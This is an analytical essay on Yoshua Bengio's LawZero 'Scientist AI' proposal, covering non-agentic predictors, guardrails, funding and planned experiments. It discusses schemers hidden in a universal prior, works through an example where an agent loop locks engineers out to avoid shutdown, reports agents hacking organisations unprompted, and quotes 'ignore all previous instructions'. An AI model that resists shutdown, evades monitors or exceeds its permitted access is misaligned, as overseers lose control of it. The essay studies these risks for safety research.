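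Some of the network's knowledge may never appear in words, and a hidden part of the network could use it to pursue a goal. The reply is that such a part would either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or have to produce many coordinated errors, a case the safety theorem covers. Without full access to the system's knowledge, safety is therefore only as secure as the argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

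### What if the posterior favours a schemer?

The dangers discussed so far arise when the Predictor differs from the posterior. Paul Christiano in 2016 and Mark Xu in 2020 described how the posterior itself could be dangerous.

Their argument concerns the universal prior, which considers every program that could have generated the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest also favours short descriptions. The argument goes as follows:

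1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them.
2. These beings might realise that somebody elsewhere uses this prior to make decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
3. They could produce data that match everything the decision-maker has seen so far, then give misleading predictions when the stakes are high.
4. If a program that generates these beings and locates their output is shorter than an honest description of our world, the posterior will favour it.

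If the schemers' program is 10 bits shorter than the other, it starts out 1,024 times as probable. The two programs have predicted everything equally well so far, so the data haven't changed that ratio. If they are the only two candidates, the posterior probability of the schemers' program is about 99.9%.

Bengio and colleagues answer a related worry about explanations that involve a malicious agent, though they don't cite this argument. They say that the posterior can describe such an agent without being one. If such an explanation became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The Predictor would also predict that the agent would cause harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

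This is a good reply if the malicious agent is part of the world that the Predictor describes, like a fraudster who has falsified a bank's accounts. It works less well against Christiano's and Xu's schemers, who would control the predictions and could give the guardrail a low estimate of the harm an answer would do. The theorem wouldn't help either, because its test for which Predictors are dangerous uses the same posterior.

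The problem may not arise in practice, because nobody has shown that the schemers' program would be shorter, and no real network could simulate a universe. The objection is therefore much stronger against the ideal posterior than against any Predictor that people could soon build. But Bengio and colleagues want a design that doesn't become more dangerous with capability. More computing power is supposed to bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, so if the posterior were unsafe, adding computing power would make the Predictor more dangerous.

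### What LawZero plans to test

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also continue training larger existing models with the new method. He hopes the models in both experiments will be less deceptive without being less capable.

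The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so they wouldn't apply to the larger models. Measuring ability has also been harder than expected. LawZero found that most openly available models did worse on standard tests after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores might therefore not be caused by the new method.

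Bengio thinks a Scientist AI could eventually be more capable than ordinary models, because it would learn causes and reason in a more structured way. Wiblin doubted this, suggesting that companies would be investing more in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

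A system that never acts may also have difficulty learning what causes what. If people use a certain coating mainly in old pipes, it is hard to tell from records of contaminated water whether the coating or the old pipes caused the contamination. An experimenter could put the coating in new pipes and test the water. The Predictor could learn from recorded experiments, but someone else would have to run new ones. Bengio agrees that choosing experiments is a job for an agent, which could use the Predictor to estimate how much each one would reveal.

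It is also unclear how large the first useful version would have to be. Bengio said when he launched LawZero that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He later told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail could need less computing power because it would specialise in predicting harm, but he accepted that a more intelligent agent might still outwit it. By then LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, which he thought was enough for a proof of concept but far too little for a full-scale model.

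If the small models turn out to be more honest, that will be evidence that separating claims from facts works, but much weaker evidence that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, because a small model may not be capable of the long, coordinated deception that the theorem is about.

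## Would a safe question-answering system stay safe once people use it?

Even if someone builds a system that answers honestly and has no goals of its own, its users will have goals, and a few lines of code are enough to make the system serve those goals.

### Turning answers into actions

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes Karnofsky's point that programmers can separate the step that calculates the best action from the step that displays it or carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring, but it also means that anyone with a tool AI can turn it into an agent by changing the last step.

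Suppose city engineers want to keep leakage below 5% for a year, and call this goal $G$. Their program repeats four steps:

1. List the available actions, such as ordering a repair, changing the pressure or sending an email.
2. For each action $a$, ask the Predictor how probable $G$ is if the program takes that action, given $x$, the record of everything so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
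4. Add the result to $x$ and start again.

In symbols, the program chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(G \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the program takes action $a$.

The Predictor still only answers questions, but the whole program is an agent that pursues $G$ and can develop the usual instrumental goals. Suppose $G$ has an 80% chance of being achieved if the program keeps running and a 50% chance if the engineers switch it off, and there is a 20% chance that they will. The overall chance is then 74%. The best available repair would raise it to 76%, but locking the engineers out of the controls would raise it to 80%. If the Predictor honestly reports both figures, the program will lock the engineers out because that gives $G$ the better chance.

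People might end up with an agent even if they ask only for a plan. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources. An honest system might therefore recommend running itself as an agent. The engineers could decline, but only if they noticed that the plan amounted to this.

### Which guarantees survive?

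Each answer can be as honest as before. The 80% is still the Predictor's best estimate, and its training gave it no reason to favour $G$. But the system as a whole now selects outputs for their effects, because the program is designed to do so.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop people from building agents on top of the Predictor. The guarantees also don't cover misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries, or deployments in which several Predictors interact.

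The guardrail can go inside the loop, where it would reject any action that raises the risk of harm too much. The paper's examples of harmful events include the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, which would cover the lockout. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he eventually wants to build agents roughly this way, by asking which actions would achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal.

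An agent needs a safe fallback. An oracle can usually decline to answer, but if an agent has already shut off a hospital's water, stopping there leaves the hospital without water.

The loop also makes the Predictor's accidental mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the Predictor overlooks a serious harm in one plan in 10,000. Engineers who ask about a single plan have a 0.01% chance of being misled, but a program that considers a million plans will encounter about 100 such mistakes. If leaving out safety measures makes a plan cheaper, a search for the cheapest plan could easily choose one whose harm the Predictor missed. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare doesn't help here, because it applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors.

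A separately trained agent could also learn to find a guardrail's blind spots, and Bengio calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes using the same network to choose actions and predict harm, and training it not to pursue success where its harm estimates are uncertain. This should help when a wrong estimate is also uncertain, but less when the network is confidently wrong. The 2026 paper leaves the safety case for such agents to future work.

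Using several Predictors creates another gap. Suppose five towns each ask their own Predictor whether they can pump a little more water from the same river. Each guardrail may estimate that its town's pumping adds little risk, even if the five together would run the river dry. The added risks accumulate much as they do over a series of answers from one system, but here no single scaffold tracks the total.

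### Why people might prefer agents

Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents because people slow tools down. By Amdahl's law, if people account for a share $h$ of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most $1/h$ times as fast.

Suppose a city uses a system that takes an hour to produce a repair plan, and an engineer takes another hour to review it. If the system becomes ten times as fast, each plan takes 1.1 hours instead of two, so the city gets 1.8 times as many plans. If it also dropped the engineer's review, it would get 20 times as many as it did originally.

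At some point the human reviewer may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by the other team's human, including misclicks.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument doesn't establish how large the advantage is or whether it would be worth the extra risk.

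Developers have moved towards agents. In his 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin recalled that a year or two earlier, models that knew a great deal struggled to navigate a web page. By the summer of 2026, some could break into other organisations' computers. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed one such case.

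These incidents show what agents can do, but not how much ordinary use has shifted from asking questions to delegating tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, attributes the shift to business sense and says users want agents.

One reply is that honest predictions are worth paying for. Bengio expects the first customers to come from fields such as banking and the military, where an unreliable agent could cause a disaster. Another is that the more agents a company uses, the more it needs something to check them. A predictor could estimate the harm from each proposed action without adding an hour of human review, so the pressure Gwern describes would also create demand for predictors.

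I find the second reply more convincing, but whether it holds depends on who bears the harm. A bank that would lose its own money has a good reason to buy a strict guardrail, but a company whose mistakes mostly hurt other people has less reason to, and might set the threshold so high that the guardrail rarely blocks anything. Governments could require a strict guardrail. Bengio thinks they would find this easier if a safe method were already competitive, because they now fear that regulation would make their countries' companies fall behind.

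### Honest answers to dangerous questions

An honest answer about how to make a poison is more useful to a poisoner than a dishonest one.

The risk of answering depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose 100,000 people ask an anonymous service about a toxin, and 100 of them want to poison somebody. If an honest answer raises each poisoner's chance of success from 1% to 10%, answering everyone leads to about nine more poisonings. Refusing everyone prevents these but leaves the other 99,900 people without an answer, including doctors who treat poisoning and engineers who protect the water supply.

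If the service instead answered only verified staff of water companies, and one in a million of them meant harm, 100,000 answers would lead to about 0.009 extra poisonings. But the service would have to verify them outside the conversation, since anyone can type "I am a water engineer". The Predictor is supposed to treat this as a claim that may be false. LawZero likewise expects "ignore all previous instructions" to have little effect, because the system would record only that somebody wrote those words, but it says this needs more study.

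Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the system gives low probabilities for recipes that won't work and withholds its answer for those that will. A poisoner could submit 100 recipes and identify the working ones by the refusals. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so it doesn't count harm from what the refusal itself reveals. Refusing every question about making the toxin would prevent this, but it would also turn away more people with good reasons to ask.

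All this assumes that the guardrail is still in place, because the Predictor doesn't refuse questions by itself. LawZero says that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but the training doesn't make the system morally good. Somebody with a copy of the system could delete the guardrail and ask anything, or use it to build an agent and tell that agent to look after itself.

The owners themselves may be the bigger problem. Bengio thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he now sees a way to prevent that loss of control. A government planning to crush its opponents would benefit from honest forecasts of what they will do. Bengio would like a coalition of countries to control advanced AI under a treaty that forbids using it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that the coalition might oppress everyone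 else, or that one member might seize control of it.

### Could it help solve the remaining safety problems?

Karnofsky hoped that a very capable tool would help so much in working out how to build safe AI that earlier work on the problem would no longer matter. Bengio has a narrower use in mind and argues that only an honest AI should design new AI systems. Companies plan to have AI systems design their successors, and a deceptive system could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to check.

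How much an honest system could help depends on which of its answers people can check:

- **"Is this theorem about the training method true?"** If the system supplies a formal proof, a proof checker can settle this.
- **"Does this training program contain a backdoor?"** Researchers can hide backdoors in some programs and see whether the system finds them, though this tests only the kinds they can think of.
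- **"How likely is this model to resist shutdown in next month's tests?"** Researchers can run the tests and score the forecast.
- **"Would it resist shutdown once it was powerful enough to succeed?"** Nobody can safely check this in advance, and it is the question people would most want answered.

The system could also suggest experiments. Bengio proposes ranking them by information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty:

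$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{H}(\text{before}) - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}(\text{after})].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model behaves well either because it is honest or because it recognises tests, and both explanations are equally likely. An experiment that points to the right explanation 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, while one that does so 60% of the time provides about 0.03.

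Asking the system to estimate an experiment's value seems to be one of the safer ways to use it, because researchers run the experiment and see the result themselves. If the estimate is too high, they may only waste some time, as long as the experiment isn't dangerous.

Researchers can't find out whether the system is honest by asking it, since a dishonest one would also say yes. They need some other reason to trust it before they rely on answers they can't check. A partly trusted system could still be useful as a second opinion. Wiblin believed Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself. He thought a monitor built very differently, even a less intelligent one, might be less likely to scheme on the model's behalf.

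### Cost, funding and time

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. Developers could keep the same networks and most of the same training techniques, changing only the training objective and how they prepare the data. A company that added an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would need roughly twice as much computing power, because it would have to train two models.

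LawZero can't yet pay for a full-scale test of this, but its resources have grown since it relied only on philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. In September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

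The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. It should support much larger experiments, but Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems. Bengio said the agentic version might take "more years than months".

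Critics worry that this will be too late. Wiblin doubted that the leading companies would have time to consider even very good results, and Bengio shares that concern. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he urges companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. A pause would give his project more time, but he is also planning for the possibility that there may not be one.

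Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers prefer to improve existing systems. Suppose fixing the worst problems would reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. A perfect replacement could then remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio answered that even a 1% risk is unacceptable and that people should pursue both approaches. Wiblin's comparison doesn't account for how many people already work on each approach. If thousands of researchers are fixing existing systems and only a few dozen are developing an alternative, one more person might reduce the risk more by joining the smaller group.

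Because time is short, Bengio proposes releasing something useful early and strengthening it later. The early versions probably won't meet all the mathematical conditions, so the first guardrail companies can use may lack the guarantee that distinguishes the approach.
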